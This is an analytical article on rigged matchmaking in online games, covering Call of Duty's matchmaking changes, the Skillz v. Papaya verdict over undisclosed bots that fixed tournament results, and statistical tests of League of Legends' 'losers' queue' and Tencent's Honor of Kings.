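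Black Ops 7 launched on November 14 with mostly Open playlists and only one Standard playlist, where skill is an important consideration in matchmaking, according to Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025). Open matchmaking later came to Warzone, the series' battle royale game, according to PCGamesN's *Warzone is getting Black Ops 7's open matchmaking in Season 1*.

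Activision changed direction again in July 2026 with Season 05, an update to Black Ops 7 that introduced a new matchmaking system in several playlists and kept others Open. Mahmoud, in *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking*, interpreted this as another step away from skill. Activision itself did not say how much skill would count. It promised better-balanced teams, a wide variety of matches, fuller matches and a better experience for groups of mixed ability, as Mahmoud reported in *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system*.

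In August, Activision published figures on the results of Open matchmaking, covering 80 percent of Black Ops 7 players from launch to Season 04. Insider Gaming reported that these players had 32.7 percent higher quit rates, 14.4 percent fewer kills per minute and 5.3 percent lower win rates in Open matches than in Standard ones. The remaining 20 percent must have won more often in Open matches, because whenever one team loses, another wins.

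The pattern resembles the 2024 results, but the evidence is weaker because players chose their own playlists. Those who looked for the single Standard playlist probably wanted even matches and may have been more willing to finish them. GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet* also reported that over 50 percent left "Not Fun" ratings. This would be the most direct evidence on enjoyment so far if the article also gave the share for Standard. But the other figures are relative changes, and if this one is too, it could mean, for example, a rise from 10 to more than 15 percent.

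Activision also said that since Season 05, quit rates had fallen in every skill group, by 41 percent for more than half of players, and that waits had become shorter. Activision was comparing two periods, and the update also changed team balancing and other features, so the fall in quit rates cannot be attributed to a change in how heavily matchmaking weighs skill. Some players disputed the claim about waits, citing a YouTuber's tests in which searches took longer.

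Black Ops 7 also allowed a test of the predicted spiral, because Open matchmaking had been the default for about eight months. If weaker players were leaving in a chain reaction, the average skill of the remaining players should have risen faster than in earlier games of the same age. Activision could measure that from its own records, but the August figures on quitting, kills and wins don't show whether this happened.

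Infinity Ward, the studio that makes the Modern Warfare games, offered both the new system and Open matchmaking in its trial of Modern Warfare 4. The finished game came out on October 23, 2026. Highton (2026) reported in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist* that the Open option was missing on the first day. Kotzer (2026) wrote in *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream* that the game seemed to rely on skill-based matches alone.

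Joe Cecot, the game's multiplayer creative director, said the studio could measure when matchmaking affects "a large percentage" of players negatively, but he would not discuss exactly how the system works. Players who prefer looser skill matching no longer have a playlist for it. An optional playlist might not satisfy the strongest of these players, because by Activision's reasoning in 2024, they would mostly meet each other there.

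## Papaya and AviaGames: bots that decided who won

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company that runs cash tournaments on mobile phones, invented opponents when it was short of them, whereas Call of Duty's matchmaker can only choose among people who are waiting to play. In hundreds of millions of tournaments, Papaya also decided where its customer would finish. A rival, Skillz, sued Papaya in 2024. The case produced internal documents, sworn testimony and a verdict, which make it the best-documented example of a game company secretly controlling who wins.

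### Solitaire for money

Skillz opened the first platform for such games in 2012, and Papaya became a direct competitor in 2019 with titles such as Solitaire Cash, Bingo Cash and Bubble Cash. Players pay to enter a tournament, everyone is supposed to get the same cards or layout, and the highest scorers win money. Skillz mostly offers contests between two people, while Papaya's tournaments had up to 20 entrants and larger prizes.

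Operators say that these are games of skill and not gambling, partly because the operator has no stake in the result. If ten people pay $5 each and the winner gets $42, the company keeps $8 whoever wins, so it has no reason to favour anyone. Skillz had to give app stores and payment processors such assurances before they would do business with it.

The business is hard to start because an operator needs liquidity, the industry's term for having enough players of similar skill to fill a tournament quickly. A newcomer with few players has to make them wait. Skillz spent heavily on finding players, while Papaya filled the empty places with bots.

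### Liquidity bots and tailored bots

In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (Cote, 2025), Denise Cote, the federal judge who heard the case in New York, quoted Papaya's own descriptions of its bots. She was deciding whether Skillz had enough evidence to go before a jury, so she read disputed facts in Skillz's favour. Papaya did not dispute that it had used bots from 2019 until at least November 2023.

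A liquidity bot is a computer-generated entrant that fills an empty place in a tournament. Papaya wrote that these bots "close tournaments faster, even if there are not enough players." It wanted people to get their results soon so they could spend their winnings entering more tournaments.

When Papaya wanted "the player to finish at some predefined rank," it used tailored bots, whose scores it set with that player in mind. The result could be a win, a loss or a specific place. All of the player's opponents in such a tournament were bots.

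Neither kind of bot played the game. Tushnet (2026), in *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, summarises later rulings in which Judge Cote described the bots as essentially scores that Papaya's algorithms assigned. Papaya attached usernames and profiles to them. If a player scores 6,000 points and the company wants her to come fourth out of ten, it needs three scores above 6,000 and six below. Unlike EOMM, an operator that sets all the other scores doesn't need to predict who will win a match.

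Bots also change how the company earns its money. If the ten-place tournament has one person and nine bots, the company collects only $5. It keeps the $5 if a bot wins, but pays out $42 and loses $37 if the person wins. If the person wins one time in ten, the company pays out $4.20 per tournament on average and keeps 80 cents, the same amount it earns per customer when all ten entrants are people.

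But the company can now choose how often the person wins. It keeps $1.50 per entry if the person wins one game in twelve, and loses 25 cents per entry if the person wins one in eight. It has a financial stake in every result, whether or not it uses its control to take more money.

### How often Papaya used them

Cote's post-trial ruling of July 27, 2026 gives figures for the whole platform. She again read the evidence in the light most favourable to Skillz, but by then a jury had found in its favour. The table gives the main figures, as Tushnet reports them.

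| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tournaments that Papaya ran, 2021–2024 | 2.6 billion |
| Tournaments with tailored bots | over 630 million |
| Bots among the participants | over 13 million |
| Human players | about 11 million |
| People who played in a tournament arranged for them to win | more than 7.3 million |
| People who played in a tournament arranged for them to lose | more than half of all players |
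| Prizes that Papaya advertised as awarded | $6.7 billion |
| Prizes that it paid to customers | roughly $2 billion |

Tailored bots appeared in about 24 percent of the tournaments. The share must have been higher while Papaya was using them, because the total includes tournaments from 2024, after it had stopped. Papaya described a tailored tournament as having only one real entrant. If so, the 630 million tailored tournaments average about 57 for each of the 11 million players, and regular players presumably had many more.

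The 13 million bots must be profiles rather than entries, because each of the 630 million tournaments had at least one bot. Each profile therefore appeared at least 48 times on average. A customer who looked through the results would have seen what seemed to be a large community of regular players, but more than half of them were bots.

Customers got about 30 cents of every dollar that Papaya advertised as prize money. The rest, $4.7 billion in total, apparently went to bots, so nobody received it.

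Bots of either kind were most common when Papaya had the fewest customers. According to dwo.co.il's *Skillz v. Papaya*, a law firm's account of the judgment, bots played in about 90 percent of cash tournaments in early 2021 and in roughly half just before Papaya stopped using them. A tournament with 20 places could have one person and 19 bots.

The evidence at trial also showed that Papaya could arrange a win for someone on a losing streak to motivate them to enter more tournaments. Electronic Arts' figures had linked such wins to a lower risk of players leaving. A matchmaker has a limited number of wins to distribute, but Papaya could give out as many as it was willing to pay for.

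The purpose of the arranged losses is less clear. In the ten-place example, a company that gives extra wins to people on losing streaks has to take wins away elsewhere to keep its usual margin, and arranged losses would do that. *When Skill-Based Isn't* (Regulatory Oversight, 2026) reports that Skillz went further and accused Papaya of using bots to replicate a casino's advantage over its customers. Settling this would require comparing the fees and prizes from tailored tournaments with those from tournaments with only human players, which the platform totals don't allow.

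### What Papaya told its players

Papaya's website stated that Solitaire Cash "has no vested interest in who wins or loses." On the app stores, Papaya promised to match customers with players of the same skill level, "so the game is totally fair and skill-based." Its help page said the company could not alter the matchmaking manually because the algorithm was "completely automated." That last statement may have been true, but an automated algorithm can still be designed to make a player lose.

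When customers asked between 2021 and 2023 whether their opponents were real, Papaya assured them more than 200 times that "we do not use bots." One player asked whether every opponent in a tournament was a real person. Papaya replied that it used no bots or computer players and that controlling tournaments manually would be unfair to the other players.

The documents that Cote quoted show how the company dealt with suspicion:

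- A policy memo told customer service staff to pass any complaint that mentioned "bot" or "AI" to management.
- Papaya closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions. The company's chief technology officer wrote that one of them "smells like trouble."
- An employee criticised a colleague's "poor judgment" for leaving open the account of a customer who had complained about bots and demanded a refund.
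- The company had a policy of deleting posts about bots from its Facebook group, and it followed that policy.
- When another customer pressed for a direct answer, executives chose to reply that the platform had "real players" and to blame rare cases of players using automated systems.

Papaya also made its bots' profiles look more human, after executives saw that more customers were noticing the bots and that this was damaging trust in the games' fairness. One employee accepted the need for bots but wrote that "the margin of their winnings should be smaller and less obvious to our players."

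That remark matters for anyone trying to detect such a system from outside, because a loss to a bot by 3,000 points looks suspicious, while a loss by 50 looks like bad luck. The customer gets no prize either way, but the narrow loss may also persuade them that they nearly won.

Papaya's representative testified that the denials were "an unfortunate mistake" by the contractor that handled customer support, not the company's position. This is hard to believe, given the evidence that executives wrote or approved some of the answers. The executives declined to answer questions about the case in their depositions, citing their constitutional right to remain silent.

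Papaya's own documents clearly show intent and covertness, two of Carroll and colleagues' four conditions for manipulation. They describe a system that people were paying to play against, whereas the only written evidence in Activision's case was a patent describing a design.

### Would players have minded?

Skillz commissioned two surveys from an economist, Andreas Groehn. The first surveyed 400 people who had played games of this type. After seeing one of Papaya's video advertisements, 45.8 percent believed that Solitaire Cash used only human players, compared with 60 percent after seeing a description assembled from Papaya's public statements.

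This survey had no control group, and Papaya asked Cote to exclude it partly for that reason. She refused because Papaya had not explained what control would have made the survey more reliable. A control group could have read a plain description that left out "fair", "skill" and "players". If half of that group had also assumed human opponents, Papaya's wording would account for only ten of the 60 percentage points. That would weaken the survey as evidence about the advertising, though the customers would have been just as wrong about the product.

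In the second survey, Groehn asked 500 people how they would react if they learned that some opponents they had believed were human were bots. He asked half whether they would stop playing and the other half whether they would continue. As a control, he also asked about waiting an hour for the results of a game.

| Answer | Opponents were bots | An hour's wait for results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
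| Likely or very likely to stop | 66.8% | 54.8% | 12.0 points |
| Unlikely or very unlikely to continue | 51.2% | 40.8% | 10.4 points |

The 66.8 percent figure has since been quoted without its control. For example, dwo.co.il gives it as the share who would stop playing if they discovered bots. But more than half of a similar sample said they would quit over an hour's delay, which suggests that people readily tell surveys they would stop. The difference due to bots is 10 to 12 points, and with about 250 people for each wording, chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large.

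The choice between "stop" and "continue" shifted the answers by 14 to 16 points, which is more than the bots did.

The control probably makes the estimate too low. Waiting an hour is a nuisance in a game that people play for quick results, so some respondents may have meant what they said about it. The 10 to 12 points measure how much worse bots are than a long wait, not how much worse they are than no change.

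Papaya had a different objection, that the survey measured how people react to being deceived, not how they feel about bots. The objection is fair, because someone might accept bots in a game that announced them and still leave a company that had lied. Groehn could have separated the two reactions by showing one group a game that disclosed its bots from the start. Cote let the jury decide how much weight the survey deserved. In a false advertising case, the combined reaction is arguably the relevant one anyway, because Papaya had told its customers something untrue.

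### What happened when the bots went away

Papaya removed its bots near the end of 2023 without telling anyone that they had existed. Its own damages expert testified that the number of tournaments then fell by only 20 percent.

Cote took the small fall as a sign of lasting network effects. Bots had let Papaya attract many customers, and by 2023 those customers could fill tournaments for one another. On this view, Papaya kept profiting from the bots after it had switched them off. But the small fall could also mean that the bots were adding little by then, and that most people would have played about as much without them.

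Both could be true if liquidity bots were decisive in 2021 and nearly useless by late 2023. Such bots matter most to a company with few customers, and the decline from 90 percent of tournaments to about half suggests that Papaya needed them less as it grew.

The number of tournaments is also a poor measure of how much people played. Suppose there are 100 tournaments with ten places each, and 50 are full of people while the other 50 have one person and nine bots. People have then paid for 550 entries. Without bots, the same 550 entries would fill 55 tournaments, a fall of 45 percent with no change in anyone's behaviour. If the number of tournaments fell by 20 percent instead, the remaining 80 would have 800 paid entries, so people would be playing more than before.

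Papaya's actual mix was surely less extreme, and it may have offered smaller tournaments after it stopped using bots. Paid entries per customer would have been more informative than the number of tournaments.

We can learn even less from the fall about tailored bots alone, because Papaya removed both kinds. If arranged wins had been keeping a large share of customers, we would expect a sharper drop among people on losing streaks, but a total for the whole platform could hide that. An A/B test that took tailored bots away from a random half of players would have measured their effect directly.

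The episode also doesn't test the survey's prediction about what people would do if they found out, because Papaya's customers had not found out.

### Papaya's defences

Papaya's representative testified that the company made less money in sessions with bots, because bots pay no entry fees. That is true of the ten-place example, where the company earns 80 cents with one customer and $8 with ten, but it earns the same amount per customer. If only one person was waiting, the company could not have run the $8 tournament, so using bots earned it 80 cents instead of nothing.

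Two of Papaya's experts concluded that human players received more prize money in total because of the bots. That may be true, but it doesn't show that players were better off. Faster tournaments let people enter more of them, which raises both the fees they pay and the prizes they win. Someone who pays $100 in fees and wins back $84 receives twice as much prize money as someone who pays $50 and wins back $42, but also loses twice as much.

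One of those experts, Randal Heeb, found that skill played a greater role than chance in Papaya's tournaments, even with the bots. Cote answered that tailored bots could stop people from winning, or let them win, however well they played. Both can be true. Skill could matter more than chance across 2.6 billion tournaments overall and still have no effect in the quarter of them where Papaya had picked the result, and customers could not tell which kind they had paid to enter.

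Papaya also argued that bots are so common in the industry that consumers "fully expect" them. Skillz's first survey gives this limited support, since 40 percent of respondents did not conclude from Papaya's description that all players were human. But Epic announced Fortnite's bots in advance, and they don't take players' entry fees. If customers had fully expected bots, Papaya would have had little reason to deny 200 times that it used them.

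Papaya also argued that it had never explicitly advertised the games as free of bots. Cote thought the issue was what a reasonable customer would understand from the advertisements, and a jury could decide that "players" and "individuals" over the age of 18 meant people.

Papaya had made similar accusations against Skillz in counterclaims, alleging that Skillz attracted customers with false statements about how it matched players and kept bots off its platform. Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya’s Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025) reported that the court ruled for Skillz on November 21, 2025, because Papaya had not shown that the statements injured it. The ruling leaves open whether Skillz's statements were true.

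### A verdict about advertising

On April 23, 2026, the jury found that Papaya had misrepresented its games as fair contests of skill among real people, according to Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*. It awarded Skillz $420 million in damages. It also advised the judge that Papaya had made $719 million in unjust profits or, by another method, had saved $652 million on acquiring users.

In July, Cote ordered Papaya to hand over the $719 million. This sum replaces the $420 million, because Skillz may recover only once for the same injury. She declined Skillz's request to either double the $719 million or triple the damages. Including about $10.1 million in legal fees, Papaya owes roughly $730 million.

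Papaya was liable for false advertising. Skillz sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets a company sue a competitor over false claims about a product. Skillz had to prove that Papaya's message was false, was likely to influence customers, was made in interstate commerce, and harmed Skillz or was likely to. It also sued under a New York law against deceptive practices. Neither claim required the court to decide whether a company may run a tournament against bots.

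Skillz asked for an injunction to stop Papaya from using bots, and Cote refused because bot use as such was not the wrong at issue. She also refused to make Papaya show a notice about its past bots to every user for six months. She doubted that many current players had seen the false advertising, which had ended more than two years earlier. The notice would also have promoted Skillz and been a burden for players to read.

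So Papaya may never tell customers who played against bots in 2022 that they did. Those customers also get none of the money, because the plaintiff was a competitor.

Papaya argued that the damages should be calculated by comparing its actual business with one that kept the bots and removed only the false statements. Cote rejected this because such a business could not have existed. Payment processors would not have served it, and consumers would not have wanted to play. Regulators might also have treated Papaya as a gambling operator if it had described its games honestly. The case did not decide that using the bots was itself illegal.

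### How solid is the $719 million?

Skillz's damages expert, Jim Bergman, found that Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to acquire each paying monthly user. To estimate how Papaya would have grown without bots, he divided its yearly growth rates by 2.10. If revenue had doubled in each of two years, for example, he would have reduced the growth rate from 100 percent to 47.6 percent, and revenue would have reached 2.2 times its starting level instead of four times. He then used the difference between actual and estimated revenue to calculate $719 million of extra profit.

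This method assigns the whole difference in costs to bots. Papaya objected that it also had a better interface, social media strategy and loyalty programme. Bergman also compared different years, 2021 to 2022 for Papaya and 2019 to 2020 for Skillz, reasoning that the companies were then at similar stages. Cote found the approach reasonable, partly because Papaya had not supplied its user numbers for earlier years.

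A court that has to settle on a sum can use an estimate like this, but as a measurement of how much money bots make, the estimate is much weaker than the A/B tests at Electronic Arts and NetEase. Skillz's revenue fell from $384 million to $152 million in two years while Papaya's rose from $163 million to $461 million. That timing fits the claim that bots took customers away from Skillz, but it can't separate the effect of the bots from the effects of everything else the two companies did.

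The jury may have had similar doubts. Bergman estimated the harm to Skillz at $637.5 million, and the jury awarded about two thirds of that.

### Appeal and collection

Papaya said in July that it would appeal, according to CTech's *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute*. CTech reported that in August Papaya was preparing its case for the federal appeals court in New York. Papaya maintains that the ruling contains significant legal and factual errors. Skillz's parent company, now called Firy, told investors in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that it could not be sure how much it would recover or when.

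Papaya obtained temporary protection in Israel from its creditors. On August 26, a Tel Aviv court refused to put its first repayment plan to a vote because the plan relied only on future profits, as PocketGamer.biz's *Israeli court rejects Papaya Gaming debt plan to repay Skillz* reported.

In October, a bankruptcy court in Delaware barred Papaya from moving money out of its US accounts, except for certain routine payments, which it must first fund from abroad. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026), the court found that Papaya had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial. In *U.S. court orders Papaya to stop moving assets outside the U.S*, Takahashi (2026) adds that Papaya had not told the New York court about transfers that would probably have changed its decision on freezing the company's US revenue.

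The Tel Aviv court heard arguments on a revised plan in November. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported on November 17 that the judge considered it very important to keep the company running and told Skillz, which opposes the plan, to present a concrete alternative.

### AviaGames

Skillz had already won a $42.9 million judgment against another maker of cash games, AviaGames. That judgment was for patent infringement, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz sues Papaya Gaming for defrauding players by using bots*, and did not establish that AviaGames had used bots or cheated its customers. GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud* nevertheless describes the accusations in the two cases as similar.

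The accusations about opponents in AviaGames' games involve named robots, adjustable win rates and replays of earlier matches. An adjustable win rate would have much the same effect as Papaya's tailored bots, because it would control how often a customer wins over many games, though not necessarily the result of each one.

Replays are harder to judge, because a real person once earned the score. If the company picked a recording at random from players of similar skill, the contest could be as fair as a live one. But if it had 1,000 recordings of the same deck and knew roughly how well the customer plays, it could choose a score that the customer would beat one time in ten, or nine times in ten, and every score would be genuine. The person in the recording also pays no new entry fee, so the company again has a stake in who wins.

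Players filed their own class action against AviaGames in a federal court in California in November 2023. They allege that the company advertised games between people but matched them with bots. In September 2024, the judge refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, a ruling that did not address whether the claims are true. Unlike Skillz's award against Papaya, a judgment for these plaintiffs would compensate people who had paid to play.

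## Testing for rigged matchmaking from outside

Skillz needed a lawsuit to get the documents that showed how Papaya's bots worked. Most players who suspect that matchmaking is rigged have only their own results and, in some games, a public record of other players' results. League of Legends, a game between two teams of five, has such a record. Its players have argued for years about a "losers' queue", the theory that the matchmaker gives weaker teammates to a player who has lost a few matches, so that player keeps losing.

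### The accusation and the denials

Believers think Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, rigs matchmaking to keep people playing, according to Mein-MMO's *LoL*. That motive is doubtful. In Electronic Arts' figures, players were most likely to stop after three losses in a row, so a matchmaker tuned for retention would probably end losing streaks.

Matt Leung-Harrison, Riot's lead gameplay designer, denied the theory in February 2024. Leung-Harrison said that ranked matches depend on rating alone and that "we're not intentionally putting bad players on your team," according to Dot Esports' *Get good*. In October 2025, Leung-Harrison told Korean players that no mechanism forces anyone's win rate to 50 percent, according to Inven Global's *The Persistent '50% Win Rate' Conspiracy*.

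Then, in August 2026, Riot confirmed that it adjusts matchmaking for people who queue with a friend. According to Sheep Esports (2026), this revived the suspicion. Riot says it makes the adjustment to keep matches fair whether people queue alone or in pairs. That is reasonable if friends coordinate better than strangers, but it means that "rating alone" doesn't fully describe the current system.

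Woznicki's *Does LoL Have 'Losers Queue'?* describes how players often post screenshots of a match in which they did well and the rest of their team did terribly. These screenshots are unrepresentative because people choose their worst matches to post. Individual statistics are also a poor guide to the information the matchmaker used. Riot Games' *dev matchmaking real talk* (2018) explains that the company rates players on wins and losses, not kills and deaths, because teams win or lose together. Five people with equal ratings can therefore finish a match with very unequal statistics.

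### Why losing streaks prove little

In even matches, the chance of losing five in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If a million people each play five matches in an evening, about 31,000 of them lose all five. Someone who plays 100 matches has an 81 percent chance of a losing streak of five or more. Over 1,000 matches, the chance of a losing streak of ten or more is about 38 percent.

Even without rigging, a match's result can also depend on earlier ones. A loss lowers a player's rating, which brings easier opponents. Under Elo's formula with K at 32, three losses to equally rated opponents cost 48 points. If the player's skill hasn't changed, their chance of winning the next one-on-one match rises to 57 percent. The effect is much weaker in a team game. If a team of five is as strong as the average of its members, one player underrated by 48 points raises the team's chance only to 51.4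 percent.

Tiredness and frustration have the opposite effect, making a player who has lost more likely to lose again. *Streaks and Coping* (2024) examined 597,680 matches from top League players and found that the players performed slightly better during winning streaks and slightly worse during losing streaks.

Pooling match records from different players can create a pattern that no individual player's results follow. Suppose half the players in a group each win 55 percent of their matches, the other half each win 45 percent, and no one's last match affects their next. Someone who has just lost is more likely to come from the weaker half, so in the pooled records a loss follows a loss 50.5 percent of the time.

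### The best public analysis

An astrophysics student who posts as renecotyfanboy has tested the theory twice. Mein-MMO's *Astrophysics student analyzes 100,000 matches in LoL to debunk a popular excuse* covered the first attempt, which used highly ranked players. For the second, renecotyfanboy collected 85 matches per player from 100 players in each of League's 31 skill divisions. Top and bottom players are rare, so renecotyfanboy cut their numbers in the sample to match the real population, leaving about 2,100 players and 178,500 matches.

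*A bit of theory*, by renecotyfanboy, explains that a losers' queue should make results depend on earlier results. To test this, renecotyfanboy fitted Markov chains, models in which the chance of winning depends on a fixed number of previous matches. A chain with no memory treats each match as a coin toss. A memory of one match requires estimating two probabilities, one after a win and one after a loss, and a memory of four matches requires 16. renecotyfanboy then compared how well chains with different memories predicted results left out of the fit.

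The method worked on simulated data. In *Validating the approach*, renecotyfanboy simulated a strong losers' queue in which players had a 31 percent chance of winning after four losses and a 69 percent chance after four wins. Using 34,000 matches, the analysis correctly found that each result depended on the previous four. It did so again in a simulation where the effect was weak for most players and strong for a few.

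A model in which each result depends only on the previous match fitted the real records best. In *Application to true data*, renecotyfanboy reports that players won 50.12 percent of the time after a win and lost 50.60 percent of the time after a loss (both ±0.17 points). Compared with a coin toss, the higher rate after a loss means about one extra loss per player in every 330 matches.

The longest streaks were 16 wins and 17 losses, which is consistent with chance. If 2,100 people each tossed a fair coin 85 times, there would be about one run of 16 or more heads on average, and a 43 percent chance of at least one run of 17 or more tails. renecotyfanboy concludes that the losers' queue either doesn't exist or hardly works.

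The small dependence on the last match may come from frustration, as renecotyfanboy suggests, but differences between players could explain it equally well. If players' underlying win rates had a standard deviation of about four percentage points, pooling the players would produce the whole pattern.

Two existing methods could help to separate these explanations:

- Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, use a type of model that can estimate each player's own tendencies together with the group's. Applied to League, it could remove the effect of pooling.
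- Sapienza and colleagues (2018), in *Individual performance in team-based online games*, divided nearly 242,000 League matches into sessions without long breaks. Frustration should fade overnight, whereas a matchmaking rule based on recent results would still apply the next morning.

### What the analysis could have missed

renecotyfanboy included only people who had played at least 200 matches in the current season. Anyone whom a losers' queue had driven away is therefore missing, and so are many of the occasional players whom a company might most want to retain.

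The analysis looked only at match results. A more direct test would check whether players get weaker teammates after a loss, but that would require the earlier records of the nine other players in every match, up to 1.6 million histories. Riot limits how fast outsiders can request data, so renecotyfanboy judged this impractical.

An average also can't exclude a matchmaking rule that targets a small group. Suppose that 5 percent of players have their chance of winning cut from 50 to 40 percent after every loss. Across all players, that lowers the chance of winning after a loss by 0.5 percentage points, less than the 0.6 points in the real data. It would add about 14 losing streaks of ten or more to the 79 expected by chance in a sample of this size, but the number expected by chance typically varies by about nine.

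The subtler simulation doesn't settle this, because it lowered almost everyone's odds. After four defeats, players' odds fell by an average of four percentage points, which is much easier to detect than the effect of a rule that leaves 95 percent of players alone.

### How many matches a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose a matchmaker tries to keep losing players by raising their chance of winning after two losses from 50 to 55 percent. The number of such matches needed is about

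n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives 80 percent power, 0.25 is the variance of an even win-or-lose match, and 0.05 is the size of the effect. In even play, only a quarter of matches follow two losses, so the test needs about 3,100 matches in total.

If the system treats only 5 percent of players, the average effect is 20 times smaller, and the test needs 400 times as many matches.

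| Test | Matches after two losses | Matches in all |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated, results pooled | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5% of players treated, results pooled | 313,600 | 1,254,400 |
| One player, chosen in advance | 784 | 3,136 |
| Each of 2,100 players separately | about 2,600 per player | about 10,000 per player |

The last row is higher because 2,100 tests of a fair system would produce about 105 false alarms at the usual 5 percent threshold. The higher requirement keeps the chance of even one false alarm at about 5 percent. Few people play 10,000 matches, and a matchmaker may change several times before they reach that number.

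renecotyfanboy's sample has about 44,000 matches that follow two losses. It would have had roughly an 18 percent chance of detecting the version that treats 5 percent of players.

A larger sample would not be enough. If 5 percent of players are treated, the pooled chance of winning rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, and the formula uses a baseline of exactly 50 percent. Falling ratings, frustration and differences between players can all shift that baseline by more than a quarter of a point. A system could also arrange wins for some players and losses for others, which might leave the pooled average unchanged.

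### Marvel Rivals

Players of NetEase's shooter Marvel Rivals suspect almost the opposite of a losers' queue. They think the game uses engagement-optimised matchmaking, which, according to PCGamesN, would give someone on a losing streak better teammates.

Much of the suspicion goes back to Electronic Arts' 2017 paper. The A.V. Club's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* quotes the paper's claim that matching by equal skill is "actually worst" for engagement, but omits the condition about draws that this result depends on. Researchers at NetEase, which makes *Marvel Rivals*, had also tested engagement-based matchmaking in two other games, so players had some reason to wonder whether *Marvel Rivals* used it too.

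On August 12, 2025, NetEase repeated its denial and promised a video about its matchmaking, according to PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals reminds players it doesn't use EOMM matchmaking* and Insider Gaming. In the video, the company said the system considers server stability and players' usual roles, according to Gfinity Esports' *NetEase Reveals the Secret to Fixing Your Marvel Rivals Losing Streak*. The game's director advised players to learn several characters.

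Players can learn some of the matchmaker's inputs from this, but they can't confirm its objective. A system built to maximise matches played could use the same information about roles and servers. As in Apex Legends, easier matches after a run of losses would not settle the dispute either.

### Honor of Kings in court

In China, a player took a similar suspicion to court. Sun Qianhe, a lawyer from Qingdao, had played more than 5,500 matches of Honor of Kings, a mobile team game from Tencent, which also owns Riot. Sun noticed that teammates seemed much worse after several wins and better after several losses, and suspected that Tencent was holding players' win rates near 50 percent. Sheep Esports' *The loser queue exists* reports that Sun sued in June 2024 to make the company publish every factor in its matchmaking. (Inven Global dates the suit to August 2025, the month of the hearing.)

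Sun's record was long enough for a useful test. If each match were an even contest, about 690 of the 5,500 would follow three straight wins, enough to detect a drop in win rate of a little over five percentage points with 80 percent power. But the test could not have identified the cause of a drop, because the rise in a player's rating after wins also brings harder matches.

According to WN Hub's *In China, Tencent is being sued over matchmaking in Honor of Kings* (2025), Tencent denied the accusation at the hearing and gave the court figures for three players who had won 76.1 percent of 752 matches, 71 percent of 2,398 and 81.6 percent of 472. These figures rule out a strict 50 percent cap on everyone, but not a system that pulls most players towards 50 percent. They are also surprising if the matchmaking is strictly skill-based, as Tencent says, because such a system should usually find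 opponents who beat a correctly rated player about half the time. The three may have been improving quickly, playing with strong friends, or too good for the available opponents.

On April 9, 2026, the court dismissed the case. It held that consumers' right to know does not extend to a matchmaking algorithm, and that cheaters could exploit a published one. Sun announced plans to appeal. The court did not need to determine whether Tencent manipulated win rates, so the ruling is not evidence either way.

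### What Tencent has disclosed

Tencent has since revealed more about its matchmaking. In November 2025, three months after the hearing, it announced a trial of a new system on randomly selected high-ranking players, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. The Chinese games site 3DM describes the new method as matching mainly by visible rank and secondarily by an ability score. Rank in Honor of Kings is counted in stars, and the change made the gaps between players much smaller:

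| Rank gap in a match | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars or fewer | 66.8% | 99.6% |
| Two stars or fewer | 36.1% | 90.7% |

So a third of matches used to include a gap of more than five stars. A lower-ranked teammate may have had a similar ability score, but players who judged by rank would have thought the game had given them someone worse. The new system should look fairer to them. The figures don't show whether rank or the ability score predicts results better, so they can't establish whether the new matches are more even.

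In August 2026, Tencent added a reputation factor to matchmaking so that players in good standing would not get teammates with a record of bad behaviour in consecutive matches. It rejected the simpler idea of a separate pool for offenders because people might break the rules on purpose to get into it and manipulate their ranks there. A separate pool would also be harsh on beginners and on players punished for a poor connection.

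The reputation rule can also make results depend on earlier ones without any rigging. A player who has just lost because a teammate gave up is less likely to get another such teammate, so their chance of winning the next match may rise.

Tencent presented the August change as a response to more than 7,000 player comments. The timing is consistent with pressure from the lawsuit, but neither report says the suit prompted either change.

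### What an auditor would need

Outsiders can use public match data to test whether players' results depend on their earlier results across a large population, and to rule out a strong losers' queue that affects everyone. They are unlikely to find a rule that targets a small group, especially if the company picks the group by something private, such as spending.

A bug occasionally reveals how a game's matchmaking works, but auditors shouldn't have to wait for one. The digital card game MTG Arena once shipped a bug that let players work out some of its matchmaking logic, as its developer acknowledged in a statement reposted by the Chinese site iyingdi.

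Auditors would gain most from also seeing everyone's hidden rating at the time of each match. A rise from 50 to 55 percent in the chance of winning corresponds to an average advantage of about 35 Elo points. If the rating gap between two teams normally has a standard deviation of 50 points, an auditor who can see the ratings needs only about 16 matches played after two losses to detect the change, instead of 784. Checking 2,100 players separately would take about 52 such matches per player. Each player would have to play about 210 matches in total to produce that many, which many active League players do in a season.

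Ratings would not expose a matchmaker that kept the teams evenly rated but gave a player teammates who were tired or playing an unfamiliar role. To catch that, an auditor would need to run the software on a saved list of waiting players, run it again with one fact about a player changed, such as their recent losses or spending, and see whether the match changes.

Finding the matchmaker's objective requires still more access. If it uses a prediction model, the auditor has to know what the model was trained to predict. The code may also use only skill, connection and waiting time, while the company sets their weights by running A/B tests and keeping whichever version brings more players back. Retention would then be the real objective though it appears nowhere in the code, so the auditor would need the test results and the reasons for each decision.

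The Chinese court worried that cheaters would exploit the algorithm if it were published, but an auditor could examine it in confidence and publish only the findings. By contrast, after the class action over Electronic Arts' sports games, players had only the company's account of what the plaintiffs had learned.

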